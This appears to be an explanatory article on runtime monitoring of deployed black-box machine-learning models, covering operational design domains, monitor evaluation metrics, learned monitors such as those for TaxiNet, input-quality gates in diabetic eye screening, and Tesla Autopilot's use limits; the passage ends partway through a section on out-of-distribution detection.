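# Monitoring the operating conditions of deployed black-box models

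## What runtime monitoring of a black-box model is

Runtime monitoring means checking each case a machine-learning model handles in service, and withholding the model's output from the rest of the system when a check fails. Engineers use it when a model is useful but makes errors that nobody can rule out in advance. It matters most for black-box models, whose users can see only the inputs and outputs.

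### A runway detector and its operator

One example is landing an aircraft by camera. A forward-facing camera takes pictures during the approach, a neural network finds the runway in each picture, and other software computes the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the picture. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a detector and added monitors to it. For each runway it finds, the network returns a rectangle, a label and a confidence score.

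Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to a neural network for vision tasks of this kind, so engineers train one instead of writing rules for pixels, even though aviation standards fix the runway markings. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes these markings: a threshold line, usually a pattern of stripes and the runway's identifier, and an aiming point 300 metres beyond the threshold.

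A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these so that the function reproduces a collection of labelled examples as closely as possible. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note that instructions determine what a conventional program does, while data essentially determine what a learned component does. Dario and colleagues trained their detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and that training does not guarantee what the detector will do at any other runway.

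If an airline buys the detector from a supplier, the supplier is the provider and the airline is the operator. The European Union's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. In Digital Policy Alert's copy of the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses the system under its own authority.

The detector may be a black box to the airline because the supplier keeps the parameters secret. It may still be one if the supplier shares every parameter, because an engineer cannot tell from a long list of numbers why a particular picture produced a particular rectangle. Dario and colleagues encounter this second problem when they consider writing safety rules about the activity of single neurons, because such rules remain opaque and give little information about the safety of the aircraft.

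A runtime monitor observes a model in service and accepts or rejects its use for each case, which here is one picture. When the monitor rejects a case, the system uses a fallback instead of the model's output. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) mentions falling back on a value from conventionally developed software, a fixed safe value, or the model's last good output. The airline's system might briefly hold the last good position and then leave the crew to rely on the other instruments.

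### Origins in dependability engineering

Safety-critical products used monitors before they used machine learning. Monitors come from dependability engineering, the discipline of keeping systems safe and working despite faults, where they checked conventional software and hardware. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) found them in the literature under names such as safety kernel, safety manager and safety bag. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), pairing a system with a monitor is common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The pairing is attractive because engineers can demand less of a complicated system if they establish high confidence in the small, simple monitor that checks it.

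Ferreira and colleagues give an example of how engineers derive such a checker. They start with a plain-language safety objective, that a mobile robot must not collide with a human, and turn it into a condition on quantities the robot can measure. The condition compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor needs only this comparison, so nobody has to understand the navigation software.

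This recipe fails at the measuring step when a neural network does the perception, because the quantity the monitor needs for comparison is the one the network is there to estimate. A laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so an emergency brake that relied on it alone would have to stop for everything. Raw camera pixels do not even give the brake an obstacle to react to.

The older discipline also separates safety from reliability. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) gives the example of a crashed system, which has minimal reliability and maximal safety because it does none of its work and damages nothing around it. That holds when stopping is harmless. A car can usually reach a low-risk state quickly, and *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) uses this by letting a safety system abandon the journey to protect the people.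 An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so if its monitor rejects the camera, the crew still has to land by other means or climb away and try again. The value of a rejection therefore depends on how good the fallback is.

### What the operator can observe

Ashmore and colleagues name four things that a monitor can watch, and all four exist in the runway example:

- The inputs. A monitor can check whether the picture is too dark or too noisy before the network processes it.
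- The environment. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors give the aircraft's position and attitude, which a monitor can compare with the conditions that the developers assumed.
- The internals of the model. Ashmore and colleagues mention disturbances that change the state of a chip in mid-operation; other monitors look for unusual patterns of neuron activity.
- The outputs. A runway that jumps across the picture from one frame to the next is suspect, whatever confidence score comes with it.

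An airline that has only an interface to the detector can still monitor the detector's inputs, environment and outputs. The restricted access affects environment monitoring least, because the airline uses its own sensors and needs nothing from the provider. Output monitoring depends more on the provider's choices. For instance, the confidence score is available only if the interface returns it, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

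A black-box monitor cannot directly observe how the network processed the picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that discards a prediction when the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features that its final stage has been shown to rely on. Such a monitor could catch cases where the picture looks valid and the network gives a confident number but has detected nothing relevant in the picture. One of the monitors proposed by Dario and colleagues also targets the model's own errors, and it reads the layer just before the output. They call this grey-box monitoring, meaning that the monitor may observe the model's internal state but may not alter the model. The airline could not install either monitor because it has access only to the model's interface.

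It is hard to say how much a black-box monitor loses without access to the model's internal activity. Ferreira and colleagues regard that activity as valuable evidence but report that results vary greatly with the method, the layer and the dataset, and that researchers have not agreed on which layer to monitor.

### Fewer uses, or weaker consequences

An operator who cannot repair a model can still limit the harm from its errors. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), and the operator can act to reduce both.

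The operator can reduce the probability of an error by using the model only in situations where errors are least likely. The airline might switch the detector on only in clear daylight and on a normal approach path. The next section covers how to specify such conditions. The operator can reduce the severity of an error by limiting what an output may trigger. The airline might show the rectangle to the crew as a cross-check and withhold it from the autopilot, or let the autopilot act on it but cap the size of any correction.

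Choosing good situations requires some idea of where the detector fails, which is hard to find out when the model is a black box. An operator can cap the correction using knowledge of the aircraft instead. If no single correction can move the flight path by more than two metres, that limit holds however wrong the rectangle is. Capping is therefore attractive to an operator who knows its own system better than the model inside it.

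Restricting a detector to advising the crew also has a drawback, because the detector then cannot be used to land the aircraft. Ashmore and colleagues say it is still an open challenge to define a monitor that provides enough protection but leaves the model enough freedom to be useful. The Simplex architecture is an established compromise that runs a high-performance controller until a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, then switches to a simpler, safer one.

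### How monitoring differs from testing and retraining

Developers test a model before release on examples whose correct answers they know. The result is an average error rate, the share of test pictures the detector got wrong. That rate helps the airline decide whether to buy the detector, but it does not identify which pictures the detector will get wrong on a particular approach. A monitor has to judge each picture as it comes in, without the correct answer.

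Monitoring changes only which of a model's outputs get through and leaves the model and its errors as they were, whereas retraining, or updating, changes the model itself. Monitoring can still help with retraining, because engineers can store rejected pictures, label them later and use them to train the next version. Ferreira and colleagues recommend this practice for its long-term effect but note that it does not guarantee immediate safety.

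The operator of a black-box model usually has to leave retraining to the provider. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) stress in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that measurements of a monitor are valid only for one particular model in one particular domain of use. So when the provider ships a new version of the detector, the airline's old measurements of its monitor are no longer valid, even if the new version is better on average.

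### The four outcomes, counted

The model is right or wrong about each case, and the monitor accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, the detector is wrong on 200 of 1,000 pictures with known answers, close to the share that Dario and colleagues measured for their detector, and a monitor sorts the pictures as follows.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
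|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Model right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Guerin and colleagues define three measures that, in the simplest setting, are shares of all cases. The safety gain is the share in which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its output, here 120 of 1,000, or 12%. The residual hazard is the share in which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, here 8%. The availability cost is the share in which the model is right and the monitor rejects its output, here 10%.

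Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's own error rate, here 12% + 8% = 20%. The monitor cannot change that total because it can only move errors from the accepted column to the rejected one.

Two further measures come from research on selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system accepts and uses the output: 780 of 1,000, or 78%. The accepted error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, 80 of 780, or about 10.3%. Both follow from the first three measures:

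coverage = 1 − safety gain − availability cost

accepted error rate = residual hazard ÷ coverage

Rejecting outputs at random lowers the residual hazard but not the accepted error rate. A monitor that rejects 22% of the pictures at random will, on average, reject 44 wrong outputs and 176 right ones, and accept 156 wrong and 624 right. The residual hazard drops from 20% to 15.6%, but the accepted error rate is 156 of 780, still 20%. The system makes fewer errors only because it accepts fewer outputs. A monitor that rejects everything has no residual hazard, but it also has no coverage and an availability cost of 80%.

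The entries in the table depend on what counts as wrong. Dario and colleagues count a whole picture as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a rectangle that matches no runway. A drawn rectangle matches if its overlap with the true rectangle is at least 70% of the area the two cover together, whereas most applications require 50%. A looser standard would move some pictures from the upper row to the lower one without any change in the detector.

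The plain count also treats all errors as equally bad and all rejections as safe. Guerin and colleagues drop both assumptions in their general definitions, which score the safety and progress of the whole system after each decision. The safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it, and can be negative. In their example, a drone must make an emergency landing, and the monitor creates danger by rejecting the only good landing site.

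Filling in the table requires labelled pictures that represent the conditions of real use. In service, the airline usually has no labels when a decision is made, so it sees only the bottom row of 780 acceptances and 220 rejections. The monitor that rejects at random would produce the same row.

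## Specifying the conditions a model may operate in

Before the airline can restrict the detector to favourable situations, someone has to specify those situations. Engineers call such a set of conditions the operational design domain (ODD).

### What an operational design domain is

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels, defines the ODD as the conditions under which an automated driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function". The definition, which Torens, Gupta and colleagues reproduce in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A lane-keeping feature might have an ODD of dry motorways in daylight.

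The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept most of this wording. Its version, which Dario and colleagues quote, drops the traffic and road features and applies to an "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains the model. An aircraft therefore has two sets of conditions. Torens and colleagues use "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system can operate safely and "ODD" for those in which the machine-learning part can. Ideally the two match, but the ODD is often smaller. If an aircraft may land at night but its detector is designed only for daylight, someone has to notice when it gets too dark for the detector. Torens and colleagues want to automate this monitoring because it adds to the pilot's workload.

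An ODD differs from an intended purpose, which the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends for a system. The detector's purpose is to find runways during landing, and its ODD specifies the distances, angles and light in which it should do so. The two overlap under the Act, which counts the conditions of use in the provider's instructions as part of the purpose. If those instructions say "daylight only", using the detector for a night landing falls outside both its ODD and its intended purpose.

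Leaving the ODD also differs from crossing a safety limit, such as the braking-distance rule for the mobile robot. Dario and colleagues point out that a model may perform worse outside its ODD without creating a hazard. An aircraft slightly too far to one side of the approach path may be outside the detector's ODD but in no danger.

Some researchers use the term in a stronger sense. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) takes the ODD to be the conditions under which using the model does not endanger the system. Under the SAE and EASA wording, the supplier's engineers choose the ODD and can write it down, but in the stronger sense it depends on how the system behaves, so somebody has to discover it. An operator who receives a written ODD has the kind the engineers chose, and may wrongly assume that using the model within it does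 not endanger the system.

### The landing cone

Dario and colleagues give their runway detector an ODD with four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings, such as threshold stripes and a centreline.
- The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the picture, with nothing in front of it.
- The aircraft is landing in clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

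The landing cone is a set of ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway.

| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll (banking to one side) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |

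All six values must be in range at once. An aircraft two nautical miles out, on the centreline and descending at 3°, is outside the cone if it is banking at 12°.

The angles make the cone narrow near the runway. The allowed height above the runway is roughly 210 to 370 metres at three nautical miles, and about 6 to 10 metres at the closest distance.

Requiring exactly one runway excludes some ordinary approaches. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways 300 metres apart, with their thresholds level. An aircraft three nautical miles out and lined up with one runway is about 3° to the side of the other, so it is inside both cones and therefore outside the ODD. At about 2.3 nautical miles, the angle to the second runway exceeds 4°, and the aircraft enters the ODD without changing course.

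Training data may not match the ODD either. Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset of runway pictures, and checked its 12,212 synthetic training images against the cone. Only 7,868, about 64%, were inside, and they removed the rest before training. The check covered only position and attitude, because the dataset does not record weather or lighting for each image.

The opposite mismatch is more dangerous for an operator. If the ODD allows an approach at −3.8° but the supplier trained on no such pictures, the aircraft can meet every written condition while the detector receives pictures of a kind it was not trained on. Torens and colleagues reduce this risk for a drone that looks for people on a landing pad by matching its ODD to the conditions of the training recordings: an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll within 10° of level.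 The recordings still may not cover every combination of values within those ranges.

### Conditions of the flight and properties of the picture

The landing cone describes the aircraft's position, but the detector receives only pixels. Dario and colleagues identify this as an unresolved ambiguity in the ODD concept. Engineers can state conditions for the system, such as position and weather, or for the model's input, such as brightness and contrast, and the two boundaries do not always match.

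The drone example shows why engineers substitute system conditions for input conditions. A person takes up too few pixels above 50 metres and too many below 20 metres. Altitude is easy to measure and largely determines a person's size in the picture, so engineers can limit apparent size by limiting altitude.

The substitution works less well for light. An airport can report clear daylight while a low sun shines into the lens or dirt on the lens blurs the runway, so a flight can meet its conditions and still produce poor images. When Dario and colleagues artificially blurred and fogged their test images, the recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so a monitor that checked only the cone could not have detected the change.

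An airline could add limits on the picture itself, such as a minimum contrast, but these are harder to interpret than a limit on distance. A pilot can judge whether three nautical miles is sensible, but the airline cannot see how much contrast the detector requires to work. The next section covers such input checks, including out-of-distribution detection.

### From a written domain to monitoring code

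Once the conditions are expressed as numbers, turning them into a monitor is mostly routine. Torens and colleagues automate this step with RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of sensor data.

An engineer first models the operational domain in a graphical tool, as a tree of items such as weather, landing pads and the state of the drone, each with its permitted values. The engineer then selects narrower ranges for the ODD. The tool exports these as a structured text file with a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, and a Python program translates the file into RTLola. Each quantity becomes an input, and each bound becomes a trigger that fires when a value crosses it. In simplified form, the drone's altitude range becomes:

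```
input flight_altitude : Float64
trigger flight_altitude < 20.0
trigger flight_altitude > 50.0
```

Somebody must still connect these names to real data. The ODD refers to "flight altitude", but the drone's autopilot records measurements under its own names and in its own formats. A wrong connection, such as using height above sea level instead of height above the landing pad, would produce a monitor that runs without errors but checks the wrong quantity.

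Torens and colleagues tried the method on logs from real and simulated drone flights, and plan to use it in flight later. A person can read and verify every line of such a monitor, which is a large advantage in certification. However, the monitor depends on the ranges it is given, and does not trigger if the detector fails under conditions within those ranges.

### Learning the boundary from simulated runs

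To find an ODD in the stronger sense, engineers need to know where the system fails. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used simulation to learn this about TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. TaxiNet uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. Torfah and colleagues treated the network as a black box and assumed no knowledge of its training images.

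Their method has six steps:

1. Define success for the whole system. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there.
2. Describe the situations to simulate. The description covered times from 6 am to 6 pm, various clouds and rain, and starting positions up to 8 metres off the centreline.
3. Run the system. They ran 500 simulations in a flight simulator and recorded whether the aircraft met the requirement at each moment.
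4. Keep only the signals that a real monitor could observe and trust. For TaxiNet, they kept the weather and the time of day and left out the camera image and the network's own output.
5. Cut the recordings into short windows and label each by what happened afterwards. A window counted as safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps after the window ended. The gap gives the system time to react.
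6. Train a classifier to predict the label from the window. They used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, and weighted the training so that it would rather raise a false alarm than miss a dangerous moment.

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) identifies the lack of correct answers at runtime as a particular difficulty for monitoring. A simulator records an aircraft's true position, so the labels used to train the monitor can depend on that position even though the monitor has no access to it at runtime.

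The first TaxiNet monitor used only weather, time of day and starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the image and disrupted the network's estimates. Alarms were much rarer under heavy afternoon cloud, when there was no shadow. This provided a usable rule for when the network was likely to be unreliable, without anyone inspecting its internals.

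The formal definition behind this work shows how much depends on the available signals. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis, restates it roughly as follows:

ODD = { σ : for every run τ with obs(τ) = σ, every continuation of τ by d steps satisfies φ }

Here φ is the requirement, τ is everything that has happened in a run, obs(τ) is the part the monitor can observe, and d is the number of steps the monitor must look ahead. If two runs produce the same observations but only one can lead to a failure, the monitor must reject both. An operator with fewer sensors therefore has a smaller ODD for the same model.

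The definition is also very strict. Cluitmans notes that a 0.1% chance of failure is enough to require an alarm. In a later formulation, Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaces certainty with a threshold λ. The monitor raises an alarm when

Σ p(τ) · μ(σ | τ) · r(τ) > λ

The sum weights the risk r(τ) of each possible run τ by the run's probability, p(τ), and by the probability that the sensors show σ during it, μ(σ | τ). An operator can then choose how much risk to accept, provided the simulated probabilities resemble the real ones.

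One round of learning is rarely enough, so Torfah and Seshia refine the monitor with counterexamples. They run it in new simulations, add its missed failures and false alarms to the training data, and learn the monitor again. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), such counterexamples can also trigger additional simulations.

Cluitmans tried a version of this loop on a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one, with 50 rounds of 2,000 runs each. Collisions fell to almost none after about 20 rounds when both cars started in the middle of a lane. But when the car had to pull out from behind the parked one, the monitor became so sensitive that in some rounds it raised an alarm in nearly every run. Torfah and colleagues warn that people start to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms.

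The loop also cannot prove that no mistakes remain, because it stops once new simulations turn up few enough of them. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes the guarantees from this kind of testing as significantly weaker than those of its own method, which verifies the monitor against a probabilistic model of the system. To use that method, an operator of a black-box model would first have to build the probabilistic model.

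### Conditions that no sensor measures

TaxiNet also showed that a monitor can miss failures when its inputs leave out an important condition. With the first monitor in place, the simulated aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the 1,000-foot markers. Black skid marks covered the centreline there, and the monitor had no information about them.

Torfah and colleagues added that information and learned a second monitor, which raised an alarm after 10 time steps on a skid-marked stretch. A simulated pilot, standing in for a human, steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet then took over again. The simulator records where the skid marks are. A real aircraft would need a runway survey or a second camera to locate them, and the software that reads the second camera could also make errors.

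Torens and colleagues mention a similar problem on roads, where an ODD can easily exclude cobblestones but a sensor may struggle to tell them from concrete. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that engineers cannot directly monitor every property they can verify at design time.

Engineers can sometimes define a condition they cannot measure directly in terms of things they can measure. One ODD language that Torens and colleagues describe lets an engineer define "light rain" by limits on droplet size and rainfall rate. Otherwise, the operator can have a person check the condition, as when a crew reads the weather report before switching the detector on. The operator can also narrow the ODD until measurable conditions imply the unmeasurable one. For example, an airline could approve the detector only for runways that it has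 inspected for skid marks. If none of this works, the condition remains an assumption, and the operator should record it as one.

Engineers can also design the system so that it depends less on the model in such conditions. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) consider an emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead using a radar, a laser, and a camera with a learned model. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The brake uses the median of the three readings, so when both conditions hold, the result is accurate whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues can prove this and focus their testing on the remaining conditions.

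### Familiar values in unfamiliar combinations

Range checks treat each quantity separately, so they can miss a failure caused by a combination of ordinary conditions. TaxiNet failed under a clear sky at three in the afternoon. Both the weather and the time are ordinary for taxiing, so a monitor with a range for each would accept them. An engineer who knows about the shadow can write an exception, and some ODD languages support such conditional rules, but it is difficult to find the combination in the first place.

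A learned monitor can find combinations of conditions, but only if the simulations include them or similar ones. Torfah and colleagues give a coarse example grid for TaxiNet with 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels and 8 starting positions. That makes 3,072 combinations, so 500 simulations can cover at most about 16% of them. The decision tree's predictions for the rest are based on the assumption that neighbouring cases behave alike. This assumption worked for shadows, which affect a whole block of afternoon hours, but the tree would probably miss a failure confined to one hour and one cloud type.

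### Language models

A general-purpose language model accepts any text, so it has no equivalent of the landing cone. An operator can still specify a domain for one application. For example, a bank that uses a model to sort complaint letters into twelve categories can require each letter to come through the complaints form, be in English and be shorter than two pages. Ordinary software can check the source and the length, and language detection is fairly reliable for a full page.

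The most important condition is that the letter is a complaint of a kind the bank has tested. Checking this requires interpreting the letter, which is the task the bank gave the model. The runway detector's operator avoids this problem because satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position independently of the camera, but the bank has no similar independent source of information about a letter. It could use a second model to check, but that model might misread the same letters as the first.

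Learning the boundary from simulation is also harder for a language model. Torfah and colleagues could describe TaxiNet's surroundings with a few features, such as the hour and the cloud cover, but it is difficult to name a similarly short list for text. The operator therefore gains more from narrowing the application than from trying to describe all the inputs on which the model works. It also becomes more important to limit what the model's answers can cause.

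### Why practitioners find monitors hard to specify

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners about these problems. Eight worked at companies in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academic researchers with industry experience. The interviews identified 17 challenges in six groups. A sample this small is better for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

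Three interviewees were unsure what the design domain was, so they could not say what training data they needed. One recalled a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. The requirement did not specify how much rain to include or how many pictures of it to collect.

Five respondents had trouble choosing what a monitor should measure and where to set the limit. Some wanted to use the model's confidence score but did not know how it related to correct behaviour. Four could see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they could not work out how it might fail. One explained, "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us".

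Even a well-specified monitor has drawbacks. Cars have little spare computing power, and a slow monitor can delay the function it protects. One interviewee complained that a second check also rejects some correct detections, which reduces availability, as discussed in the previous section. Another objected that companies shift all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when both should contribute.

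A written ODD can replace "varying weather" with specific ranges, but it does not give a supplier a reason to disclose how its model fails. The TaxiNet method helps more when a supplier does not disclose failures, because it requires only the ability to run the model in a realistic simulator. An operator with neither a simulator nor the supplier's cooperation has to rely on the written ODD and its own experience of using the model.

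### Limits in the manual: Tesla Autopilot

Specifying an operating condition protects people only if violating it triggers a response. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board noted in its 2017 report that the owner's manual described the steering function as intended for limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic, but that the car let drivers use it elsewhere. The board recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

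In March 2019, another Tesla driver using Autopilot died when the car hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's 2020 report listed Tesla's failure to limit the system's use among the contributing factors. Tesla had told the board that ODD limits do not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where it is suitable. That makes the driver the runtime monitor, which works only if drivers know the limits and act on them. Yet road type is one of the easier conditions for a car to check, since digital maps record it.

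The NTSB can only recommend changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update with more warnings and checks on the driver. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the update was adequate. It cited crashes in updated cars and noted that drivers could reverse part of the update.

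## Checking inputs before the model runs

Even when an approach stays inside the landing cone, the image sent to the detector can be blank, late or out of focus. Input checks examine the data itself and reject faulty inputs before the model processes them.

### Format, range and freshness

The simplest checks are ordinary code. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They list several properties of data as worth monitoring before it reaches a model, including whether it is complete, fresh and consistent, and whether it matches a schema, which is a written description of the fields that should arrive and the type and permitted values of each. They warn that errors at this stage can pass unnoticed into a model that is itself working properly.

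For the runway detector, the schema might require a colour picture of a fixed size, a time stamp and the six position and attitude values. A range rule may catch a wrongly connected value only some of the time. Suppose the drone's altitude rule accepts values from 20 to 50 metres, but the heights arrive in feet. The rule catches the mistake at 100 feet because 100 is out of range, but it accepts 40 feet even though the drone is only 12 metres up.

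Missing data can also pass a range rule. If the roll sensor drops out and the software fills the gap with a zero, the monitor receives the value for level flight, which is well inside the limits. The monitor therefore has to check for missing values before any step that fills them in.

A freshness rule compares the time stamp with the current time. An airliner on approach covers roughly 70 metres a second, so a picture half a second old shows the aircraft's position 35 metres back. A consistency rule compares fields with each other or with their previous values. For example, the distance to the runway should shrink from one picture to the next.

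Range rules can prevent many errors if the model would otherwise run far outside its conditions. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested this with their landing-pad drone, with mannequins in place of people. On six of twelve flights, they deliberately broke a limit on height, speed or camera angle. In a labelled sample of 587 pictures from all the flights, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the pictures that met the limits, these figures were 87% and 96%. An operator who rarely breaks the limits would gain much less from the check, and the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins within them.

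### Sensor health and picture quality

A broken sensor can deliver data that passes all the checks described so far. If a camera freezes, it may keep sending the same well-formed picture, and the receiving software may give each copy a new time stamp. Electronic noise almost always makes separate pictures differ slightly, so several identical ones in a row indicate a fault. The airline can also compare sensors that measure the same thing, such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which both track position.

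A quality gate tests whether the data is good enough for the model's task. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution* (2025) describes one for automated farm machinery, where bad weather can prevent a perception system from detecting obstacles. The gate may use fixed limits, such as a minimum brightness, or be a trained model, which makes errors of its own.

### The gate in diabetic eye screening

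Some of the best figures on a quality gate in use come from screening for diabetic retinopathy. This is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and it can lead to blindness. The commercial system IDx-DR grades photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them.

IDx-DR contains two algorithms. The first checks whether four photographs, two of each eye, show the right part of the retina and have adequate focus, colour balance and exposure. The second looks for disease, but only if the photographs pass. If they fail, the camera operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and can try again.

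In the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise the system, the gate refused 33 of the 852 patients who had a completed expert grading, or 3.9% (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). The rate was this low partly because staff could retake the photographs several times and use drops to widen patients' pupils. Only about 65% of patients completed the photographs at the first attempt, and about 24% needed the drops.

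For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a system developed by Google. They found that conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that nurses often took images in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

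Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, examined 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. They used no pupil-widening drops and allowed no retakes after IDx-DR had judged the photographs insufficient.

| Result | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff could not obtain the photographs | 92 | 10.5% |
| IDx-DR refused the photographs | 228 | 26.1% |
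| IDx-DR gave a grade | 555 | 63.4% |

IDx-DR's input check was probably not too strict. Among cases with photographs, only 5.1% had images that IDx-DR refused but ophthalmologists could grade. Loosening the check would therefore have helped little compared with taking better photographs. Among patients whose pupils Hunfeld and colleagues measured, IDx-DR could grade only 32% of those with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres. The photographer's practice also mattered. For one medical student, the refusal rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

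Refused patients differ systematically from those who receive a grade. In the German hospital, their average age was 61, compared with 46 for the others. In the American trial, 10 of the 33 refused patients had disease that needed a specialist's attention, a slightly higher share than among patients with a grade. A clinic that records a refusal as "nothing found" would therefore overlook people who are at least as likely to be ill as the rest.

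An input check can also be too lenient. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders in India judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade from the photographs, but the software accepted 46 of those 50. It graded over 99% of all eyes, a far higher share than IDx-DR graded in Germany, partly because it accepted photographs that experts could not read. Products also apply different limits. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR refused 84 patients, and a rival, RetCAD, then refused 21 of the patients IDx-DR had accepted.

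Published accuracy figures often leave out images rejected as ungradable. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, found that the studies it covered lacked data on ungradable images, and cites another review in which nearly 31 studies had excluded such images from their results. A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. According to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, the system in that study detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases among 7,651 patients. To estimate how many of its own patients the system will help, a clinic also needs to know how many will not have usable photographs.

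### A detector of unfamiliar pictures

A person has to set the threshold for a quality gate, whereas a detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs takes its limits from the training data and rejects inputs that differ too much from it. Torens and colleagues built a simple OOD detector for their drone. They interviewed experts on machine perception, chose four image properties, and scaled each to between 0 and 1.

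| Property | How to compute it | What a low value may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Convert the picture to grey, average the pixels and divide by 255 | Underexposure (a high value may indicate overexposure) |
| Saturation | Average the strength of colour over all pixels and divide by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | Measure how widely the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels | Low contrast |
| Edge amount | Find the share of pixels where the grey level changes sharply | Blur |

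The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

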